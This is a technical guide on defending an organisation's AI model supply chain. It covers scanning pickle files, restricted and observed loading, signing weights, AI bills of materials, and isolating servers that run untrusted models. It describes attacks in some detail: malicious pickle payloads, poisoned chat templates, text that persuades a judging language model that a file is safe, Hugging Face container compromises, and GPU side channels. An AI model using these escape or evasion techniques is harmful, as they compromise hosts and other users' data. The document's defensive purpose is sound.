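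Those results depend on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also write text into the file to persuade the judging model that the file is safe. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but one attempt is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. A firm that adopts such a tool should stay on one version of the judging model and rerun the benchmark before switching to another.

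The false-alarm rate matters so much because malicious files are rare. Suppose the firm scans 1,000 pickle files, one of which is malicious, with a scanner that catches it. If the scanner has a 25% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 250 harmless files, and reviewing every alarm at half an hour each takes roughly 125 hours. If the rate is 0.7%, it flags about seven harmless files, and the review takes about four hours. A reviewer who has cleared 200 false alarms is also likely to clear the malicious file by mistake.

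Malicious files may well be rarer than one in 1,000. In the largest test of observed loading, described below, about one file in 3,400 was malicious. At that rate, even the scanner that wrongly flags 0.7% of safe files would raise about 24 false alarms for each real one.

Restricted loaders allow only listed functions, so they don't need to determine whether a file is malicious. PyTorch has included one, the weights-only loader, since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list is short and fixed, and it stops loading if a file requires any other function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, tested it on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. It blocked all the malicious models, but also 95 of the harmless ones. Their own tool, also called PickleBall, creates a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code to find which functions its models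 need. This analysis takes about 14 seconds. The tool also blocked all 84 malicious models, but failed to load 51 of the harmless ones.

Most of those failures involved a few model families and libraries. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. The weights-only loader refused 95 models, all from four libraries for images, speech and text labelling, and loaded every model from the other 12 libraries. A firm that mainly uses language models may therefore see few refusals, but it should still check whether each library leaves the restriction on. The maintainers of flair, the text-labelling library, had switched it off in their own loading code so that their models would load.

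A restricted loader could fail if an attacker found a harmful way to combine permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues had seen no such attack but could not rule one out.

Observed loading looks for an attack's effects, however the attack works. MOAT, the tool in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loads a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Loading a model is predictable, so the list of expected actions is short. The researchers built their lists from about 1,600 models they assumed were harmless, and needed only 27 different entries across three frameworks. None of those entries covers contacting an outside server while loading a local file.

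The researchers then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This is the strongest evidence on false alarms for any of the three approaches, because the test used a large collection of files from the public hub instead of a benchmark. The evidence on missed attacks is much weaker, since nobody inspected the files that MOAT passed, and the test left out about 10,800 files that needed extra software. The test also covered only loading, so a firm should record a few requests as well to catch code that acts later.

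| Tool | Approach | Test files | Harmless files wrongly stopped | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Scanner | 959 harmless, 92 malicious | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Same | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DITTO | Scanner with a language model | Same | 0.7% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 252 harmless, 84 malicious | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | Same | 20.2% | 0% |
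| MOAT, earlier labels | Observed loading | 254 harmless, 80 malicious | 0% | 26.2% |
| MOAT, its authors' labels | Observed loading | 275 harmless, 59 malicious | 0% | 0% |

The scanners' percentages cover only the files each could open. ModelScan could not process about a fifth of the benchmark, and PickleScan's 0% leaves out seven malicious files with unusually packaged pickle data. The procedure therefore stops at any file a scanner cannot open.

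MOAT has two rows because researchers disagree about what counts as malicious. MOAT reclassified 21 files, most of which only print a message, since printing does not harm the computer. The earlier labels count these files as attacks because the printed message shows that the file can run code. The earlier labels seem more useful to a firm deciding which files to let in, because an honest publisher has little reason to put such code in a weights file, and the next version may do more than print.

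The teams' results for their own tools deserve some caution, but a rival team has checked one of them. MOAT reran PickleBall on nearly the same files and found that it stopped 52 of 254 harmless models, close to the original figure. Both later teams also concluded, separately, that one file in the PickleBall collection was mislabeled and harmless.

An attacker who knows about observed loading can try to hide from it. MOAT has no defence against a file that detects the recording and then does nothing harmful, though the MOAT paper reports no known example of such a model file in circulation. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines and debugging tools before it acted. It was an ordinary Windows program, not a model file, but people who spread malware through model hubs clearly have the technique.

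The three approaches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them together. The scanner goes first because it takes little compute and runs none of the file's code. The restricted loader then converts the file, and observed loading follows only if the file has passed both earlier steps.

### The case for banning pickle

A firm could avoid most of this trouble by refusing all pickle files. The rule is easy to state and automate, and it does not depend on a list of dangerous functions or a reviewer's alertness. The check should examine each file's contents, because file names are unreliable. Of 1,266 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle because of their extensions, and for which Hugging Face had no scan result, 580 did not need it.

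How much a firm loses by refusing pickle files depends on which models it wants. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in pickle. Qin and colleagues looked at similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3%. The two studies identified pickle files differently, but the large gap suggests that publishers of new models are moving away from the format. Developers released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in Safetensors, so a firm that refuses pickle files could still use them. Teams that work with speech recordings or object detection would lose access to considerably more models.

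The firm can still use some of those models by converting them. A disposable machine opens the pickle file with the weights-only loader and writes the numbers to a new Safetensors file. If the loader refuses the file, the firm can ask the publisher for a Safetensors version or look for another model. It could also load the file without restrictions on the same machine, but a hostile file would then control that machine and could write any numbers to the output. The Safetensors format would still keep code out of the converted weights, but the firm would have to treat them as if an attacker had chosen them.

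Using a stranger's conversion of a model is worse than converting it in-house, because it adds another unknown publisher. A firm that converts a model itself should run the same inputs through the original and the converted version on the disposable machine and compare the outputs.

A ban on pickle files in production is the right choice for this firm, with conversion as the only exception. The 30 teams share one language model, so they would give up very little, and a single hostile pickle file in the serving engine could reach all of them. The operator should also set the engine to accept only Safetensors, so that loading any other format fails. A laboratory that depends on YOLO might reasonably allow pickle files and run PickleBall or observed loading on each one.

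### The adapter and the plug-in in intake

Suppose the contracts adapter's folder contains weights in Safetensors, a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and a small pickle file with the publisher's training settings. Kellas and colleagues found leftover pickle files of training settings with adapted versions of several well-known language models. The engine does not need the pickle file to answer questions, so the download job should not fetch it.

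The tokenizer and template can come from the base model. If the adapter works badly with them, the publisher may have trained it on a different template. A reviewer should compare that template line by line with the base model's before approving it. A difference that adds instructions, or that depends on a particular phrase in the user's message, is a reason to reject the adapter.

MOAT has no ready-made list for checking the observed load in vLLM, and it estimates that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add a new framework. A simpler method may be enough here. The team first loads an adapter it trained itself and records every file, program and network address involved. It then loads the contracts adapter in the same version of the engine and compares the two records. They should be nearly identical apart from the names of the adapter files, so any extra program or connection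 will be easy to see.

The plug-in cannot follow the same path, because refusing code would mean refusing the plug-in, and it has no weights to convert. A reviewer has to read its code, and should reject it if it downloads further code or instructions while running, as the fake Privacy Filter's script did. The reviewer should also list the network addresses it needs. A tool that searches the firm's documents needs to reach the document service, and the publisher would have to explain any other address on the list.

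## Signing weights and recording their origin

The platform team examines the files once, at intake, but the firm then copies them twice, keeps them for months and loads them many times. At each load, it needs to know who vouched for the files and that nobody has changed them since. The promotion record already contains a hash for each file, but anyone who can edit both a file and its recorded hash can hide a change. Signing the list of hashes prevents this, because an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for an altered list without the signer's key or account.

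### From file hashes to one signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature covers all the files that belong to a model:

1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the folder.
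2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before a load, the verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the list.

The model passes only if the signature is valid and every file matches. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends running this check right after download and, ideally, again just before the software loads the model into memory.

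Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let someone combine signed files from different versions of a model, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A single hash over the whole folder would prevent that, but a user who needs only the Safetensors files would have to download and check everything else too.

How much hashing delays the loading of a model depends largely on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the delay with 140 GB of files on a cloud machine with a fairly slow disk. Hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing them afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. At that rate, a separate pass over the firm's 65 GB base model would take about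 nine minutes.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash models of a terabyte or more at every stage, and proposes using graphics processors instead. In Kliukovkin's test, however, the disk was the bottleneck, so a firm should measure its disk speed before buying anything.

### A manifest with six files

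Suppose a publisher signs a model that consists of four weight files, a configuration file and a chat template. The hashes here are invented, and they are shortened because a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| File | Size | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 17 GB | 3fa9…c21e |
| Weights, part 2 | 17 GB | b850…77d4 |
| Weights, part 3 | 17 GB | 81c4…0f6a |
| Weights, part 4 | 14 GB | 5d1e…a938 |
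| Configuration | 2 kB | c6f2…4b07 |
| Chat template | 17 kB | 09ab…e5c3 |

The list takes up less than a kilobyte, and that is all the publisher signs.

If one byte changes in part 3, the verifier computes a completely different hash for that file. The signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but part 3 no longer matches the hash listed there, so the tool rejects the model. An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the signature would then fail. Verification also fails if a file is deleted. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite model and removed its configuration file, and the model then failed the check.

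Suppose the publisher left the chat template out of the manifest, and someone replaces it with a poisoned one like those that Fogel and colleagues tested. The five listed files still match and the signature is still valid, so whether the tool notices the sixth file depends on how it treats unlisted files. In the instructions for its signed models, IBM tells users to make sure they have not added any files, which suggests that an extra file makes the check fail. IBM also has the tool skip two paths that hold only Git's bookkeeping.

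The option to skip paths is useful but easy to misuse. If an engineer edits a template locally, sees the check fail and adds the template to the skipped paths, every later check will ignore that template. A template that the engine reads from another folder also goes unchecked. The observed load in the evaluation zone already recorded every file the engine opened, so the platform team can compare that record with the manifest and investigate any model file missing from the manifest.

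### Long-lived keys and short-lived identities

Publishers have traditionally signed software with a private key that they keep for years, while customers hold the matching public key or certificate. This method works offline and is easy to understand, but anyone who steals the key can sign anything in the publisher's name. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of what a leaked key makes possible.

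Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the stored key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models:

1. The person or automated job that wants to sign proves its identity through a login provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity, which is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
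4. A verifier states which identity and login provider it expects. The tool checks them against the certificate and confirms that the log has the entry.

The log entry lets people verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

| | Long-lived key | Short-lived identity |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | The key | Control of the signer's account or signing job |
| How the publisher can notice misuse | Someone finds a bad file with a valid signature | An unexpected entry appears in the log |
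| What the verifier needs | The public key or certificate | The expected identity and login provider, and access to Sigstore's services |
| What outsiders can see | Only what the publisher releases | Who signed, and when |

A rogue employee with access to the signing account could still sign a model in the company's name. The log would only expose this, provided somebody at the company reads the entries, so Sigstore's description of the log as a way to prevent such releases seems slightly too strong.

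The firm's production servers have no internet access, so they could not use the public Sigstore service. Kliukovkin recommends keys or certificates for closed networks like this, and the OpenSSF format also allows a private Sigstore installation. The firm can still use Sigstore in the intake zone to check the publisher's signature, which requires adding Sigstore's addresses to the short list of sites that intake may contact. When an approver accepts the component, the firm's approval system signs a new manifest with the firm's own key. The copy jobs and storage administrators should have no access to that key, or one stolen account could both change a file and sign the result. The signing tool can also use a key stored on a separate hardware device, according to PyPI's *Model Signing*.

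### Signatures, build attestations and bills of materials

Vendors may offer any of three records as evidence of a model's origin, and buyers often treat them as interchangeable.

| Record | Question it answers | Example for the contracts adapter | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who vouched for exactly these files? | The publisher's account signed this manifest | How the publisher made the files |
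| Build attestation | How did someone make them, and from what? | A named training job produced the adapter from a stated revision of gpt-oss-120b and a stated dataset | Whether the statement is true and the data was clean |
| Bill of materials | What does the system contain? | The contracts service uses this base model, adapter, plug-in and version of vLLM | Whether any of those parts is safe |

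A build attestation is a signed statement, so its value depends on who signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises first deciding whether to trust the signer, then checking the signature, and only then relying on the content. If a signer turns out to have lied, the firm should trust that signer less in future.

Compressed models show why a signature cannot replace a build attestation. A developer's signature on its full-size weights does not cover the smaller GGUF file that a volunteer makes from them. The volunteer can sign that file, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had added a backdoor, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

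It would help if other people could repeat the compression from the developer's weights and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether publishers disclose enough for that. None recorded the environment in which the publisher compressed the model, such as the compiler and its settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. In up to 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable, so only the environment was missing.

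Different compilers can round some calculations differently and so produce different files from the same weights. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files that one publisher had made from four Qwen models. When they used only the information on the models' pages, one of the eight rebuilt files matched the original. After they supplied a compiler setting and the compression type for each block of weights, seven matched on x86 processors, the kind in most servers. The compiler setting that made results agree across machines had a negligible effect on quality in the one model they checked for this.

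They also tested whether a statistical comparison could replace an exact match. It detected tampering spread evenly across the weights once the changes exceeded a certain amount, but it missed a small targeted edit. An exact match is therefore much better evidence that the weights have not been altered.

A firm that compresses models itself can avoid most of this difficulty. It should record the hash of the original weights, the tool's version, the compiler settings and the compression type of each block. It should also keep any calibration file the compression used. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one of these files from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks came out different. With these records, a second engineer can repeat the compression and compare hashes. A match shows that nobody tampered with the compression, but if the original weights contain a backdoor, both copies will contain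 it.

### The G7 fields for a model

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials on May 12, 2026. The G7 countries' cyber agencies produced it in collaboration with the European Commission. ANSSI, France's agency, announced the list in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which co-led the work with Italy's agency, hosts a copy.

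The elements fall into seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The group for models has 13 fields. For the contracts adapter, the firm could fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for the contracts adapter |
|---|---|
| Name | The name on the hub |
| Identifier | The hub address and full commit identifier |
| Version | Unknown |
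| Timestamp | Date of the publisher's last change |
| Producer | The account name, with a note that nobody has confirmed who owns it |
| Description, including lineage | Reads supply contracts; adapts gpt-oss-120b |
| Hash value | The hash of the manifest |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Properties | LoRA adapter, with its size |
| Input and output | Text in, text out |
| Training | Unknown |
| Licence | As the hub page states |
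| External references | Link to the hub page |

The G7 document states that these fields "are not mandatory" and do not create requirements, standards or legislation, but that some countries may already require part of the information by law. For example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to supply a software bill of materials, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). That document, by the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies, covers software in general.

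The G7 fields don't include a separate one for lineage, the chain of models from which a model was derived. Lineage goes in the description with intended uses and known limitations, where software cannot easily search it. A firm that wants to find everything built on a bad base model should record the parent model's hash separately. The G7 hash field also allows a vendor to hash only the weights, leaving out the chat template, so the firm should ask for a hash of the whole manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using the manifest hash to refer to a model by one value across different documents.

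A general software bill of materials may leave out even more. CISA's guidance allows authors to exclude files that are not code, although they may include configuration files that matter for security. A vendor could follow it and omit the weights and template entirely. Under the guidance, authors should also state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, which is useful for AI components too. It distinguishes a vendor that doesn't know what data the adapter was trained on from one that chooses not to name its base model.

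Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on bills of materials until July 2025, liked many of the groups but called many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. That criticism applies much less to names, commit identifiers and hashes. The firm could require those fields, plus producer and lineage, and accept gaps elsewhere. According to the G7 document, a bill of materials is not enough by itself and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

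### What a valid signature proves

Red Hat's poisoned adapter would pass a signature check if its maker signed it. Verification does not run the model, so it cannot detect a backdoor, even one that would be obvious in testing. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

An impostor can also produce a valid signature. The owner of the fake Privacy Filter repository could have signed it with their own account, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who expected that account. It would have failed only for users who knew which identity OpenAI signs with and checked for it. Users therefore need to get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as the developer's own website.

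Kliukovkin describes another limit. If the firm accepts anything a trusted publisher has signed, someone who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, because both have genuine signatures. The verifier should therefore also require the right model name and version or, better, the exact hash in the promotion record.

Signing is most useful inside the organisation. If every engine checks the organisation's own signature before it loads a model, an insider with write access to the production store would also need the signing key to load altered weights. The same check catches files swapped during transfer or altered in a server's cache.

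Hashes also help with recalls. If testers discover next month that the contracts adapter leaks data, the team can search its records and disks for the adapter's hashes and find every identical copy, even under another name. The search will miss any model that someone made by merging the adapter into the base weights, because the merged files have new hashes. To find those models, the team needs lineage records or, failing that, statistical tests that compare the weights.

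A firm that checks exact hashes against a well-protected promotion record gets most of the benefits of signing. Adding its own signature also protects it if somebody tampers with the record, and takes little extra work once the hashing is in place. A small team should get the hash check running first.

### Who signs models

Signing became practical in 2025, when Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing library (Google, 2025). Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on the models' pages and a public certificate that customers can use to check the files themselves.

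OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. Publishers have nothing new to learn, which probably matters a lot for adoption. But the signature shows only which account uploaded the files. A stranger who uploads a modified copy of a well-known model also gets a valid signature, under the stranger's name.

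In 2025, Sigstore and Red Hat both described integrating model signing with the Hugging Face hub as a possibility, and neither reported that it existed. A publisher can still sign a model there without built-in support, because the signature is an ordinary file that can be stored with the weights. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

Kliukovkin found that publishers, including NVIDIA, had adopted signing by July 2026, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual job. The contracts adapter will most likely have no signature. Refusing every unsigned component would probably rule out much of what the 30 teams want, so the firm can instead record that the publisher's signature is missing, rely on its other checks and sign the files itself when it approves them.

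### Checking signatures at deployment

A signature protects a system only if a program refuses to continue when the check fails. Sigstore has a tool for this on Kubernetes, which runs software in pods (groups of one or more containers). According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the tool adds a step to a pod that checks the signature before the main program starts. If the check fails, the pod does not start.

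Sigstore introduced the tool in 2025 as an alpha version. Red Hat has since included it in a commercial product, according to Kliukovkin. The alpha version acted only on pods that had a particular label when Kubernetes created them. If an engineer forgets the label, the model runs unchecked and the engineer gets no warning. The firm should therefore have Kubernetes reject any production pod that lacks the label.

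The way a model reaches the server determines which tools can check it. Kliukovkin compared four delivery methods in KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. Two package the model as a software image and name it in the pod's description, so a policy tool can check its signature before the pod starts, although current tools may need extra configuration. In the other two, which include ordinary downloads from cloud storage or Hugging Face, KServe's own program fetches the files after Kubernetes has accepted the pod, so a check at the acceptance stage cannot examine them. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the program that downloads the files, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

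Whichever tool the firm uses, a missing signature has to count as a failure, because otherwise an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. A verifier that crashes or cannot find its certificate must also count as one. Kliukovkin accepts the drawback that someone who can damage the files can also stop the service from starting. A mode that only logs a warning is useful for a few weeks while teams fix old deployments, but it does not block anything.

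The check also verifies the files only as they are when it runs. Other containers in the same pod may be able to change them on disk afterwards, and Kubernetes does not repeat the check if only the main program restarts. Giving the engine a read-only copy that no other container can write to removes most of this risk.

Adapters need one more precaution because an engine such as vLLM can load them while it is running. A check that runs when the pod starts will cover the base model but miss any adapter loaded later. The firm can put the signature check in the service that sends load requests to the engine and block all other access to the loading function. Or it can turn off runtime loading and restart the engine for each new adapter. Restarting is simpler and sends every adapter through the startup check, but all 30 teams would have to wait while 65 GB of weights reload.

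## Isolating the machines that run unverified models

After the file and signature checks, the firm still has to run the contracts adapter and plug-in before it can trust them, so it should choose the machine assuming that at least one is malicious. A malicious component can reach anything its machine shares with other work, such as the operating system, graphics driver, network or credentials.

### The 2024 Hugging Face findings

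Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try models on its website by loading them on Hugging Face's own servers. In 2024, researchers from Wiz, the company behind the SAP findings, uploaded a model to see where it would run. The model was a copy of gpt2, a small public language model, with its pickle file changed to run their code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format.

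The code ran and gave the researchers a command line on the server. They then changed the model so that it answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command whenever a question contained a secret keyword.

The model ran in a container, which has its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. The container was part of a cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together, on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's machines get their credentials from a local address called the metadata service, and nothing stopped the container from querying it too. The model's code obtained the machine's credentials this way, and the researchers used them to list the other workloads in the cluster and read stored secrets. By Wiz's account, this opened a way to other customers' models.

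Wiz found a separate weakness in Spaces, where users host small applications. Hugging Face builds a software image from instructions that users supply. The finished application ran in a well-confined environment, but the build step did not. It could read and overwrite every image in an internal registry, including those of other customers. An attacker could have used a malicious Space to replace their applications, even if they had never interacted with that Space.

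Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the metadata service and to require a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes, published its own account and adopted Wiz's monitoring product, so Wiz had a commercial interest in the story. Wiz calls its method a container escape, but the steps it describes relied on a credential the container could reach and did not require a kernel flaw. Stronger container isolation would not have helped if the container could still reach the metadata service.

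The risk from pickle files has shrunk since then, but Wiz found ways into customers' data at two other hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean (Wiz, *NVIDIAScape*, 2025). Containers have also become harder to rely on.

### Levels of isolation, from a process to a separate account

| Level | What the workload still shares | What gets across | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Kernel, files, network, credentials | Any hostile code, unless file permissions stop it | None |
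| Container | Kernel, graphics driver | Flaws in the kernel, the driver or the container software | Almost none |
| Container with a filtered kernel interface | Graphics driver, a small part of the kernel | Flaws in the driver functions that the filter allows | Under 3% for 95% of one company's applications |
| Small virtual machine | Physical hardware and the software that divides it | Flaws in that software or in shared folders | About 2% to 5% for inference on ordinary processors |
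| Dedicated machine | Network, storage, management services | Stolen credentials, exposed services | A whole machine, however little it does |
| Separate cloud account | The provider, and any access granted between accounts | Flaws in the provider's services, overly broad grants | Mostly staff time |

When a data scientist loads a model in a notebook, it runs in a separate process. The operating system keeps one process from reading another's memory, but two processes under the same user account can open the same files and use the same credentials. This separation protects against crashes but does very little against hostile code.

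Containers add almost no overhead because they don't start a second operating system. As *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains, programs in containers run directly on the host's kernel, so their isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's. A kernel flaw can let a program escape its container and get into all the others on the machine.

AI systems now help researchers find such flaws quickly. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had been published since January, and that the security company Depthfirst argued in autumn 2026 that containers are no longer a security boundary. The number of vulnerabilities overstates the danger, since most kernel bugs don't let anyone out of a container. For example, exploiting a bug that an AI system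 from the company XBOW discovered requires network administration rights, which a container that serves a model doesn't need.

Still, an attacker needs only one usable flaw that the firm has not patched. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes a kernel flaw, caused by one wrong exclamation mark in the code, that let an ordinary user escape a container and take over the machine. Kernel developers fixed it on February 5, 2026, and a security firm published a full technical account on June 8, so anyone who had not patched by then was at serious risk. Attackers also use old flaws. iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that in June 2026 CISA warned of attacks exploiting a kernel flaw from 2022.

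A filtered kernel interface reduces how much of the kernel a container can reach. gVisor, an open-source tool, puts a program between the container and the kernel. That program handles the container's system calls itself and can make only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. Calls to the graphics driver are an exception: gVisor forwards those on its allowlist to the host and blocks the rest. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, gVisor is still much less effective against flaws in the driver than against flaws elsewhere in the kernel.

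The published measurements of gVisor's overhead come from other kinds of work. In an article published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the financial technology company Ant reported that, after considerable tuning, overhead was less than 1% for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%. Overhead should also be low for model serving, because programs communicate with a graphics processor mostly through shared memory, where gVisor adds none, as Perot (2023) explains in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*. A more practical difficulty is that each gVisor release works only with certain driver versions, so the firm may have to wait for a gVisor update before it can install a driver patch.

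A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, separates it from its neighbours. Hypervisors are much smaller than the Linux kernel, so they expose less code to attackers. But one researcher has found four flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A critical KVM flaw earned its finder $250,000, which suggests such flaws are still fairly hard to find.

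Small virtual machines leave out features their workloads don't need. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short cloud jobs, doesn't support graphics processors, so it suits plug-ins but not large models. Kata Containers, a similar system, used about 184 MB of extra memory per workload in the tests in *Quark* (2023), which is a lot for a tiny program but negligible compared with the memory a language model uses.

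The speed cost depends on the work. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on ordinary processors and found that a plain virtual machine was 1.82% to 5.38% slower than the bare machine. With graphics processors, the results vary more:

- Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, trained three kinds of model on eight older processors. Training took 13% longer on average in a virtual machine, and up to 37% longer for an image model that needed a lot of data preparation on the main processor.
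- IBM's engineers tuned virtual machines with eight newer processors and came close to the speed of the bare machine in every experiment, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

Answering questions with a language model needs little data preparation, so the firm can probably expect a result closer to IBM's, as long as someone does the tuning.

A dedicated machine also removes the shared hypervisor, but it is expensive. Bitchebe and Balmau give Amazon's rate for a machine with eight A100 processors as $32.77 to $40.96 an hour. A two-day test would cost about $1,570 to $1,970, even if it used only one of the processors.

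A separate cloud account limits which credentials, storage and networks a workload can reach, which is why the firm already keeps production in its own account. But virtual machines from two accounts may run on the same physical server, so a firm should combine a separate account with one of the other levels. It can do this without buying a machine.

### Flaws in the container software for graphics processors

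Containers that use a graphics processor also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the graphics driver when they start. Parts of the toolkit run on the host with full administrator rights, and Wiz and others have disclosed serious flaws in it three years in a row.

| Disclosed | Type of flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Escape from the container to the host | Critical | NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete |
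| July 2025 | A privileged helper accepted settings from the container's image | 9.0 | Versions after 1.17.7 |
| July 2026 | A gap between checking something and using it | 8.5 | Version 1.19.1 |

The 2026 flaw, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), is the same general kind as the Diffusers flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, no workaround meets its standards, so updating is the only good fix. runC, the program that starts most ordinary containers, had three flaws in 2025. Each let a container redirect runC to sensitive files on the host, according to Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access*.

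An attacker exploits the 2025 toolkit flaw through a software image, so it doesn't matter whether the server is reachable from the internet. The flaw is therefore a direct concern for the evaluation zone, which exists to run images that nobody trusts yet. If the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container controls only that virtual machine. Wiz recommends using at least one strong barrier of this kind rather than relying on containers alone.

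Serving engines also have flaws, commonly mistakes in handling outside data, such as the one behind Ollama's memory leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists errors in reading model files and user data among the ways an attacker could take over a serving program or steal data from its memory. The firm cannot prevent every such error, but it can control what else the program holds in memory. For example, if a test engine holds only invented contracts, a leak would expose little.

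### Sharing a graphics processor

The cheapest way to share a graphics processor is to let several programs take turns, or to run them side by side with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. The service divides the computing units but not the caches or the paths to memory, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). One program can slow another, and a fault may spread between them. Sharing this way is reasonable among programs that the firm trusts equally.

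*Guardian* (2024) describes a system meant to strengthen this kind of sharing in software. The system rewrites each program so that it can use only its own region of the processor's memory. This added an average overhead of 4% to common library functions and 10% to 13% to several small neural networks. The programs still share one driver, so the system doesn't protect against flaws in it.

Hardware partitions provide stronger isolation. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU splits one processor into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) points out that only high-end data-centre processors have this feature. The partition sizes are fixed, so some capacity usually goes to waste. The partitions also share a connection to the main processor, and a study covered in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) found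 that they share a cache of memory addresses, which two programs could use to signal to each other.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a larger gap in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a main processor and a graphics processor in one module. The hardware counts how often a program uses each block of main memory and moves busy blocks closer to the graphics processor. All partitions share the counters, and one driver does the moving. A program in one partition can measure delays in its own memory moves and so learn about activity in another partition. The researchers used this in two ways:

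- **Spying on a neighbour.** They could tell which of several language models a neighbour was running with about 90% accuracy. They estimated the length of its prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average, a token being a short piece of text.
- **Sending messages.** Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% errors.

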